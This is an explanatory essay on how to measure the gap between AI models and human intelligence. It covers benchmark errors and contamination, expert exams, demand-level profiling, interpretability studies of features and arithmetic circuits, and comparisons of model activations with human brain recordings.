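SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software, had some faults that could lower a model's score and others that could raise it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a test accepts only the original programmer's solution, a model that has memorised that solution will pass, while a model that works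 out a different correct one will fail. A very high score on such a benchmark may therefore partly reflect memorisation.

Total scores hide all this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish every answer to every item, and offers a starting collection of 10.7 million answers to more than 160,000 items. Researchers can use such data to look for items that strong models fail and weak ones pass, which are often marked against a wrong answer. A sudden improvement on old items but not on new ones of the same difficulty would suggest contamination.

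### What expert exams establish

As models began to score near the maximum on ordinary exams, researchers wrote harder ones. *Humanity's Last Exam*, from early 2025, has 2,500 questions by specialists in many fields, each with a short answer that can be checked. It accepted only questions that the leading models of the time answered incorrectly.

This rule makes the exam hard, but it also biases the measured gap between people and models. It removed questions that models could answer, and no matching rule removed questions that people could answer, so the initial scores were bound to make models look weak. The rule also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers.

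Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, after Epoch had fixed errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath. A faulty answer key can't plausibly explain a rise of that size. Whatever the exam leaves out, models can now solve problems that almost no human can.

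It is less clear what else a high score shows. A person who could solve these problems would almost certainly be a capable research mathematician, able to choose a worthwhile question, notice a flawed proof and explain a result to colleagues. In people, these skills develop together over years of training. A model could have learned to solve problems with checkable answers without learning the other skills to the same standard, so its ability to do research has to be judged from its research rather than from the score. *Humanity's Last Exam* similarly says that a high score alone wouldn't suggest AGI or an ability to do research independently.

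### Changing the items

Changing a test's items can help show whether a model has learned an ability or a set of familiar answers. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did this with letter puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? The usual answer is *ijl*. They then gave people and three GPT models similar puzzles that used a reordered alphabet, with the new order included in the question. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply.

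Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new puzzles also require keeping track of each letter's position, which those models were bad at. They found that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it could run code to track the positions. The models' skill was less flexible than a person's, but the change had also made the puzzles harder for models for a reason that had little to do with analogy. Researchers who alter a test item therefore need to check that it still measures the same ability.

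Even a change in wording or layout can change which of two models scores higher. De Langis and colleagues tested models on 30 versions of each task that differed only in phrasing and layout. When one version put either Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B at least ten percentage points ahead of the other, another version put the same model at least ten points behind 16% of the time. A single version of a test is therefore a poor basis for ranking two similar models, let alone for comparing either with people.

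### Rating what each item demands

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", starts from the test items. Zhou and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2026, and the ADeLe Team has summarised it for a wider audience. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as attention, comprehension, logical reasoning and judging one's own knowledge, several fields of knowledge, and how unusual an item is and how long it would take a person.

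Experts described what an item requires at each level of each scale, and a language model uses these descriptions to rate thousands of items. The researchers then test models on the items and plot each model's success against the level of demand. Suppose a model usually succeeds on items up to level 4 for knowledge of chemistry but only up to level 2 for logical reasoning. If it fails an item that needs level 1 chemistry and level 4 logic, it probably failed because of the logic.

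The team also used the ratings to check what benchmarks measure, by comparing what 14 of them are said to test with what their items require. SciBench, a benchmark of science problems, had the highest overlap, at 40%. Nine had no overlap, including the SAT and LSAT, two American admissions exams.

The most important test of the method is whether it predicts a model's results on tasks the model hasn't been tested on. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the *AUROC*, the chance that the method rates success as more likely on a random item the model got right than on a random item it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. Across 15 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for new items from familiar tasks and from 0.73 to 0.85 for items from unfamiliar tasks. The small drop is encouraging, because a profile that only described the original test would be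 much less useful on a different one.

ADeLe doesn't remove the problem of invariance. The levels describe what a task demands of a human, and different things may be hard for machines. If there were a scale for memory, repeating 50 digits would get a very high rating, though a model can do it by copying. The method can expose such mistakes, because a scale that didn't fit models would predict their results poorly. But good predictions don't prove that a model's "reasoning" and a person's are the same ability. The models tested go up only to OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the team says more powerful systems need a new version of the scales.

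### When behaviour is enough

For many purposes, we don't need to know whether a model has the same ability as a person. A company that wants software to copy out long numbers can rely on the digit-span result, because that is what the models did in the test. A benchmark can also be useful without measuring any human trait. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same.

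Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new tests for abilities specific to AI. Such tests would help compare models with each other, but they wouldn't measure how far models are from people, because that requires giving both the same tasks. Tasks that matter in themselves, such as diagnosing patients, are the best candidates, since a correct diagnosis is equally useful whether a person or a model makes it.

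Behaviour on tests is a less reliable guide to what a system will do in situations that no test has covered. Two systems can give the same answers to every item while using different methods, one of which will fail when circumstances change. More testing helps, but nobody can test every situation in advance, so some researchers look inside models for the method itself. If they could tell that a model solves a problem by a general procedure rather than by matching it to remembered examples, they would have a reason to expect it to succeed on new problems.

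## What could features and circuits show about the gap?

A system that answers 36 + 59 correctly could have reached 95 in several ways. It could have stored the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It could follow the procedure that children learn at school: add the last digits, carry the 1 and add the tens. Or it could combine partial rules, none of which gives the answer by itself. For example, one rule might estimate that the sum is within four of 92, and another might give 5 as the last digit whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, these rules give 95, because it is the only number from 88 to 96 that ends in 5.

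A test of two-digit sums can't distinguish these methods, because all three get every question right. On longer numbers, such as 136 + 259, the stored table is useless, the carrying procedure works at any length, and the partial rules work only while the estimate stays within a few units of the correct sum.

### Looking inside a model

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a neural network's methods from its internal activity. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that interpretability has lagged behind the growth in what models can do.

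A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Training sets the *weights*, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons. When the network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its *activation*. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns across many neurons that seem to represent a property or concept.

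Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the pattern (1, 1) stands for "bridge" and (1, −1) for "fruit". Activations of (3, 1) then contain two units of bridge and one of fruit. Neither neuron represents either concept by itself. The pattern for a third concept would have to overlap with at least one of these two patterns, so activating it would also partly activate bridge, fruit or both.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate such overlapping patterns. It takes a layer's activations, *x*, turns them into a much longer list of numbers, *f*, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training minimises a quantity such as

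‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for entries in the list that aren't zero. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each pattern with only a few entries. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and give it a label.

A feature's label is a guess until someone changes the feature and sees how the model's behavior changes. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

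A circuit is a set of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. One way to find its parts is *ablation*, which means disabling a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. If disabling some neurons ruins a model's subtraction but doesn't affect its spelling, those neurons are probably part of a subtraction circuit.

*Attribution graphs* show how features affect one another on a single input. Researchers first build a replacement model that uses features in place of many of the original's neurons. They trace how much each feature raises or lowers the others and the final answer, then delete the weak connections. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graph also includes error terms for the difference. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the same features in the original model.

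### How language models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open-weight models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using short problems such as "226 − 68 =" that the models answered correctly. To locate the arithmetic circuit, they replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards the other problem's answer. A few attention components carried the numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, where later layers produced the answer.

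They then checked the circuit's *faithfulness*, how closely it reproduces what the full model does, by replacing everything outside it with average activations:

F = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(model) − N(nothing))

N is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer, and "nothing" means that every component is set to its average activation. If N is 1 for the full model, 0.5 for nothing and 0.98 for the circuit, F is 0.96. That was the average faithfulness in Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely. N measures how close the correct answer's score is to the top score, so an F of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit answers 96% of problems correctly.

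About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the later part of the circuit. When the researchers plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, they often saw a simple rule. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180. Others were active when a number was even or in a certain range. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like these. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their rules, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest score.

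Ablation supported this account. Disabling all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and cut accuracy on other problems by less. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that didn't apply. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a memorised table or a general algorithm.

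They also looked at why the models make mistakes. On average, the problems the models got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones they got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The mistakes therefore don't seem to come from too few rules applying, and adding more rules of the same quality might not fix them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for totals near 92. A parallel path included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. A model's own explanation can therefore be a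 poor guide to its method, though many people would give the same explanation after estimating the answer.

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no addition sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the minute at which a measurement would end. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

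Both studies found that the models combine partial rules, but they give different impressions of how general those rules are. "Bag of heuristics" suggests many special cases, whereas in the journal example the model uses one rule in situations that have little in common on the surface. The methods may partly explain the difference, since Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons on bare arithmetic problems, while Lindsey and colleagues followed a feature into ordinary text. The studies also examined different models.

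Neither result shows that models are further from people than their arithmetic scores suggest. Llama 3 processes 226 as a single unit, so it has no separate digits to carry, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. The Anthropic graphs are also a selective sample, because the published cases are successes and the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

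### Three kinds of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) offers a way to interpret such findings. It starts from the philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and distinguishes three kinds of understanding by what each connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. The evidence for it is a feature that responds to the thing however someone describes it, activates most strongly only for that thing, and changes the model's output when researchers change the feature. The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets all three conditions. A feature that responded equally to every famous landmark would fail the second.

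*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, including facts that change. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It nearly always chose legal moves, even after an opening that its trainers had excluded from the training data. Working out which moves are legal from a list of past moves is hard because a single move can change the colour of many discs.

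To find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, researchers used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations. For a yes-or-no fact, a linear probe calculates **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the list of activations and training sets **w** and *b*. A positive result means yes. Linear probes trained to tell whether each disc was black or white did badly, but a later team's linear probes were almost perfect at telling whether it belonged to the player about to move. The activations already contained the information, in a form the first team hadn't thought to look for.

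A successful probe shows only that the information is present. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, so it was using the record.

*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. The evidence for it is a compact circuit that works out the answers to a class of problems, including ones outside the training data. The best example is a one-layer model that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. The model first memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

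Inside the model, researchers found that numbers had become angles on a circle and addition had become rotation. For the numbers *a* and *b*, the score of each possible answer *c* is roughly

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

with the sum taken over five values of *k*. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. With only *k* = 1, an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, which is almost as good. Larger values of *k* penalise near misses more heavily but give high scores to some distant wrong answers, so the model needs several values together. By disabling the rotation circuit and the rest of the network in turn, the researchers could watch the circuit grow during training while the memorised answers faded.

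Beckmann and Queloz, using terms that mirror Cattell's, call this understanding *crystallised* because the circuit forms during training and then stays fixed. *Fluid* understanding would mean finding a new rule while working on a new problem. They name ARC-AGI's grid puzzles as the main test of fluid understanding, but the high scores that models now get on ARC-AGI-2 don't show what kind of mechanism produced them.

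The three kinds describe mechanisms within a model. One model may have a general circuit for one task and memorised answers for another, so the scheme doesn't place the model as a whole on a scale or measure how far it is from human-level intelligence.

### Models as collections of shallow circuits

Some critics think that language models consist almost entirely of heuristics. On this view, a model is an enormous collection of shallow circuits, each only a few steps long. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence, but the layers are wide enough to run a great many short circuits in parallel. Training adds more circuits, and the model looks intelligent because some combination of them fits almost every question people ask. It would still be fragile on questions that none of them fit.

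Even Othello-GPT gives this view some support. Researchers found that the model has narrow rules as well as a record of the board. One rule, for example, updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Near the end of a game, the model also seemed to rely less on its record, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then.

But a shallow circuit can be general. The rotation circuit fits in one layer and handles every sum on its loop. Shallow circuits can also work in sequence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced those features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". A model that writes out its reasoning can chain many more steps, because its output becomes part of its next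 input.

Some weights also seem to matter across many tasks and others only in special cases. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues removed the special-case weights. The model got worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically. This result is hard to explain if every ability is just a collection of special cases.

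Beckmann and Queloz take a middle position. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary in expertise and rarely consult one another. In one example, a model had a circuit that correctly followed the logic of an argument, but other circuits often overrode it when the premises were implausible. They think people differ from models because people can override their heuristics and look for simpler principles.

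Psychologists have long known that people can judge an argument by its logic but often judge it partly by whether they believe its conclusion, so this failure isn't unique to models. A model with shallow circuits would be behind people if it lacked general methods more often than they do, or more often used shortcuts despite having such methods, but shallow circuits alone don't show this. Measuring the difference would require comparable data on people's methods, which nobody has.

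### Candidate measures of the gap

Five quantities might turn findings like these into a measure of the gap. None has a human baseline, and nobody has validated any of them as a measure of distance from human level.

| Quantity | What researchers would compute | What might count as nearer to human level | Examined so far in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of features | Share of a fixed list of human concepts for which the model has a feature that affects its output | Covering the concepts that a stated group of people have | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) |
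| Reuse | Share of suitable tasks in which the model relies on the same feature or circuit | One mechanism serving many tasks | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) |
| Circuit size | Number of connections needed to do a task at a fixed level of performance | A smaller circuit | OpenAI's small experimental models (2025) |
| Consistency of the world model | How often the model's behaviour fits a single account of the situation | Fewer contradictions than people show | Othello-GPT and other small specialised models |
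| Coherence under weight changes | Share of small changes to weights that alter the output in an orderly way | More orderly changes | Networks that each draw one image (2025) |

The last column lists models in which researchers have studied the underlying property, often without calculating the quantity itself. None of these studies measured a leading model from 2026.

*Range of features* is the easiest to imagine as a score. A researcher could list 1,000 concepts that nearly all adults have and look for a feature matching each one, using Beckmann and Queloz's three conditions. Failing to find a feature would be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the search might have missed it and the number of features found depends partly on the tool. Finding one would show that the model represents the concept, but not that it can use the concept well.

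*Reuse* is closer to what people usually mean by general intelligence, since a general ability should work wherever it is useful. Lindsey and colleagues measured a version of it across languages. They gave models the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, then divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. If 60 features were active in English and 50 in French, with 30 in common, the overlap would be 30/80, or about 38%. In the middle layers, the overlap was higher for translations than for unrelated paragraphs. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

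That is encouraging, because the more capable model also reused more. But a comparison of two models can't establish that reuse generally increases with intelligence, and nobody knows how much overlap a bilingual person would have. Total overlap wouldn't be the goal anyway, because a model has to represent which language it is using.

*Circuit size* comes from OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

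One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task detects quotation marks, records whether each is single or double, finds the opening one and copies its type. It contains two neurons from one layer and a small part of the attention mechanism from another. The circuit still works after the researchers remove the rest of the model, and deleting its few connections makes the model fail the task.

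For a model of fixed size, forcing more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models could have both simpler circuits and greater capability, so compact methods don't have to reduce performance, at least on easy tasks. This doesn't show that a smaller circuit is more human, because nobody can isolate the circuit a person uses for a task such as punctuation and compare the two. OpenAI uses circuit size to measure how easily people can understand a model, and a crude shortcut can be smaller than a general method unless the test includes cases where the shortcut fails. The company also says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

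Researchers can test the *consistency of a world model* through behaviour as well as internal activity. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested the behaviour of a model that had learned to predict the paths of planets. They trained it further on new physics tasks, such as predicting the forces on the planets. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have applied them to those tasks, but this one didn't. It behaved as if it had learned separate shortcuts for separate tasks.

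This complements the Othello result, since a model can predict one thing very well without having the general account that would help it predict another. Many people can catch a ball but wrongly explain the forces on it, so a comparison with people couldn't require the model to be perfectly consistent with Newton's laws. The standard would have to be how consistent a stated group of people is on the same tasks.

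### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that the same behaviour can come from very different internal organisation. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputs a colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image.

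The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing ones they liked. A program then randomly changed the networks behind the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons, and people chose again. The researchers trained the second network with *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks. It makes many small adjustments to the weights, each of which reduces the difference between the network's image and a fixed target.

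The networks are so simple that a researcher can draw each neuron's activation at every pixel as a picture. In the bred network, many of these pictures show recognisable parts or regularities of the final image. The network can represent symmetry once, for instance with a neuron that gives the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, and later neurons that build on it can then be symmetrical too. In the conventionally trained network, the pictures look like disorganised patchworks.

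Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several pieces, and entangled because changing one aspect of the image also disturbs others. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent aspects separate. Kumar and colleagues compare the first to tangled software full of copied code and the second to a well-organised program.

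The difference between the two networks became visible in their images when the researchers varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight smoothly opened and closed the skull's mouth while the rest of the face kept its structure. Changes to the conventionally trained network tended to distort the image incoherently. The mouth is a chosen example, so a proper measure would need to report results for all the weights and use judges who didn't know which network produced each image.

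The comparison also can't show which difference between the two networks' histories made the bred one tidier. The bred network grew from a smaller one, people guided it without a fixed target, and evolution could choose a different mathematical function for each neuron. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs the same calculations, which makes the structural comparison fairer. They don't blame gradient descent itself, since using it differently might produce tidier networks.

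Two of the researchers later tested whether the organisation has practical consequences. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks' tendency to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. In one experiment, networks had to reproduce the V-shaped function *y* = |*x*|. The researchers built some by hand so that a single weight could change the slope of both sides of the V, and trained others in the usual way.

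They then trained every network on only the right half of the V, repeatedly switching the target to a different slope and back. A network that represents the symmetry once should keep the two sides matched, but one that represents each side separately may get worse at the left side while it trains on the right. The unified networks forgot substantially less, both here and in a similar experiment with images.

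The advantage appeared only when the new training fitted the network's existing structure. Teaching a symmetrical network an asymmetrical pattern, or changing the slope too much, could break its organisation. A person can learn that one butterfly has a damaged wing without forgetting that most butterflies are symmetrical, but these networks can't yet handle exceptions in a comparable way.

### From image networks to language models

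The skull networks show that a network can perform well without being well organised internally. This applies to language models too, since a benchmark score depends only on their outputs. But the skull networks don't show that language models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues call that a hypothesis and describe Picbreeder as a toy domain.

Language models may be different. A network that has to reproduce one fixed picture can do so just as well if it treats the left eye and the right eye separately. A language model has to predict an endless variety of sentences, so training should favour mechanisms that work in many of them. The addition feature that also helps to date journal articles and the rotation circuit both came from models trained by gradient descent, so this kind of training can produce unified mechanisms.

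Other evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation mattered only for that operation. This might be a sign of fracture, or it might happen only because division and addition need different rules.

The method is also hard to apply to language models. The picture network's entire output is a single image, so a viewer can see whether a skull's mouth has opened without damage to the rest of the face. Nobody can inspect everything a language model might write, so a researcher who changed one of its weights would have to choose a sample of prompts and decide what counted as an orderly change in the answers, and the score would depend on both choices.

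Researchers may be more likely to find a connection by studying forgetting. They could take several language models with similar benchmark scores, measure how much each reuses its circuits, train them all on the same new material, and see which forget the least of their earlier training. If the models with more reuse forgot less, the measurement of reuse would have predicted a difference in learning that the benchmark scores did not show. Lehman and Stanley's experiments make this worth trying, but they involved only small networks for curves and images.

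## How closely do a model's internals match a human brain?

Measuring the gap by looking inside a model requires comparable measurements of the human brain. Researchers can't yet trace features and circuits in a person as they do in a model, but they can count the brain's cells and connections, record its activity while someone listens to a story, and compare its broad organisation with a model's.

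### Counting the parts

The simplest comparison is between the number of parameters in a model and the number of neurons or synapses (the junctions through which neurons affect one another) in a brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of them are in the cortex, the outer layer responsible for most language and reasoning, and each cortical neuron has very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and about 6.7 million artificial neurons, counting the units in its feed-forward layers.

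| Units compared | Model | Brain | Model's size relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and neurons | 405 billion | 86 billion | 4.7 times as large |
| Parameters and cortical synapses, at 1,000 per neuron | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 1/40 |
| Parameters and cortical synapses, at 10,000 per neuron | 405 billion | 160 trillion | 1/400 |
| Neurons and neurons | 6.7 million | 86 billion | 1/13,000 |

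A synapse is the brain's closest counterpart to a parameter, because both affect how strongly one unit influences another. But a parameter is a precise number that stays fixed while people use the model, whereas a synapse is noisy and can change in strength within seconds as well as over years. A biological neuron probably also does more calculation than an artificial one, and nobody knows how many parameters it would take to match that extra calculation.

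The result also depends on how much of the brain one counts, since large parts of the cortex deal with vision and movement. If language took up 5% of the cortex and each neuron had 1,000 synapses, Llama would have about half as many parameters as the language areas have synapses.

Even if researchers agreed on a conversion rate, size would be a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, although nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

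### Predicting brain activity

A more informative method tests whether a model's activations can predict a person's brain activity. Many studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), for example, uses recordings of nine people listening to stories from a radio programme, with 3,737 samples for fitting and 291 for testing.

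Researchers give the model the same stories and record the activations in one of its layers. For each voxel, they then fit a regression:

predicted activity = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The *x* values are the language model's activations. The fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* but doesn't change the language model. Finally, the researchers use the regression to predict brain activity during a part of the recording they left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the recorded activity.

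No model could reach a correlation of 1, because a person's recordings differ even when the person hears the same story twice. The highest correlation that a perfect model could reach is the *noise ceiling*. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give a standard formula for the average of *n* recordings:

ceiling = √(*S* / (*S* + *N*/*n*))

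*S* is the variance in the voxel's activity that the story causes, and *N* is the variance of the noise. If *S* is 1 and *N* is 3, the ceiling is 0.5 for a single recording and 0.87 for the average of nine. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.35 with a single recording would then get a brain score of 0.35 / 0.5, or 70%.

This score is easy to misread because a correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance. The model therefore accounts for 49% of the variance that a perfect model could explain. The ceiling is also easy to get wrong. Two recordings of this voxel would correlate at only 0.25 because both contain noise, and using 0.25 as the ceiling would give the model an impossible score of 140%. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers often make this kind of mistake.

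They also found that existing methods set the ceiling too low in various settings, which makes models look more brain-like than they are. One method counts consistent differences between people as noise. If it gave a ceiling of 0.4 for the voxel above, the model's score would rise from 70% to 88%.

Some papers, including *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, base the ceiling on how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's. A score of 100% means the model predicts that person's activity as well as other human brains do. This ceiling is the field's closest equivalent to a human baseline, but it applies only to the chosen brain areas and stories.

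### Whether better models match the brain better

Most of this research concerns the human language network, a group of areas mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when people read or hear sentences. If brain scores measured progress towards human-level intelligence, they should keep rising as models improve.

In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues compared models of eight sizes with five sets of brain recordings, using 34 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) that covered about 300 billion tokens of text. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the match with the brain peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell. The match followed the models' *formal* competence, their grasp of the rules and patterns of language, more closely than their *functional*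 competence, their ability to use language for purposes such as reasoning.

Other studies find that the match stops improving early as models grow or train on more data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a study by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain nearly as well as the best models trained on billions of words. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used recordings of 112 people who listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Across six models from three families, increasing the size from about 7 billion parameters to 13 or 14 billion did not systematically improve the match.

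Studies differ on whether larger language models match the brain better. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites some in which brain scores rose with the number of parameters and others in which they levelled off once models reached human-level linguistic competence. Both results could be true if the studies that found a rise mostly covered models below that level. A larger model also gives the regression more activations to combine, which might raise its score without making it more brain-like. Even untrained models, whose weights are random, match the brain to some degree, so a score above zero doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

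One experiment suggests that what language models share with the brain is useful for linguistic tasks. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares models that lost much of their match to brain recordings through training against control models that kept it. Both kinds of training were meant to preserve the ability to predict text, but the models that lost much of their match did worse on linguistic tasks. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the training might also have damaged something the controls didn't account for.

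All these results are limited as measures of general intelligence because the language network does only part of the brain's work. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) describes research by Fedorenko and colleagues, which found that the network isn't activated by tasks that involve numbers, understanding actions or working out what someone else believes. A model could therefore match the network perfectly and still be unable to do arithmetic. Models may also have kept getting closer to human-level intelligence after 8 billion tokens, even though their match to the network peaked there.

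### Representational similarity

*Representational similarity analysis* compares a model with a brain without fitting a regression. Researchers present the same items to both and measure, within each, how different the responses to every pair of items are. They then check whether the two sets of differences agree. Here is an invented example:

| Pair of words | Difference in the model | Difference in the brain |
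|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 1 | 3 |
| Cat, hammer | 8 | 5 |
| Dog, hammer | 9 | 6 |

The pairs come in the same order in both columns, so their rank correlation is 1, even though the model and the brain have different numbers of units and different scales. But the result depends on which items are compared. With a list of animals and tools, a model could match the brain closely just by separating the animals from the tools, even if it represented a wolf and a hamster as nearly the same.

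Researchers can also measure the similarity between two models' internals. In 2024, Huh and colleagues used such comparisons to argue for the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. If brains share this representation, a model's similarity to a brain might show how far the model has converged on it.

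The main objection is that the networks may have similar internals because they were trained on similar data. Photographs and sentences both come from people, who tend to photograph and write about the same things. Two students who learned geography from the same atlas would agree about a border even if the atlas had it wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that similarity alone doesn't justify strong conclusions about the structure of reality.

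Whether the shared representation is true matters less for measuring the gap. A model that copied the structure of human concepts from human writing would still have human-like concepts in that respect. But the similarity would be poor evidence that it could form such concepts by itself in an unfamiliar field, as people sometimes do. To test whether networks converge only because their training data is similar, researchers could train them on data with much less in common, such as ordinary text and instrument readings that nobody had labelled or selected.

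### A workspace in language models

A model could also be organised like a brain without having similar patterns of activity. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

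Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked their main results on two other Claude models. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the words the model produces from then on, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the activations. Researchers can use these directions to read which words the model is disposed to produce, or to replace one concept with another. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that combine a small number of these directions the *J-space*.

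They then tested whether the J-space does what a workspace should:

- Asked to think of a sport, the model had "soccer" in its J-space just before naming it. When the researchers swapped this for "rugby", the model said "rugby".
- Told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the model had "nine" and then "seven" in its J-space, though it wrote neither.
- Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.
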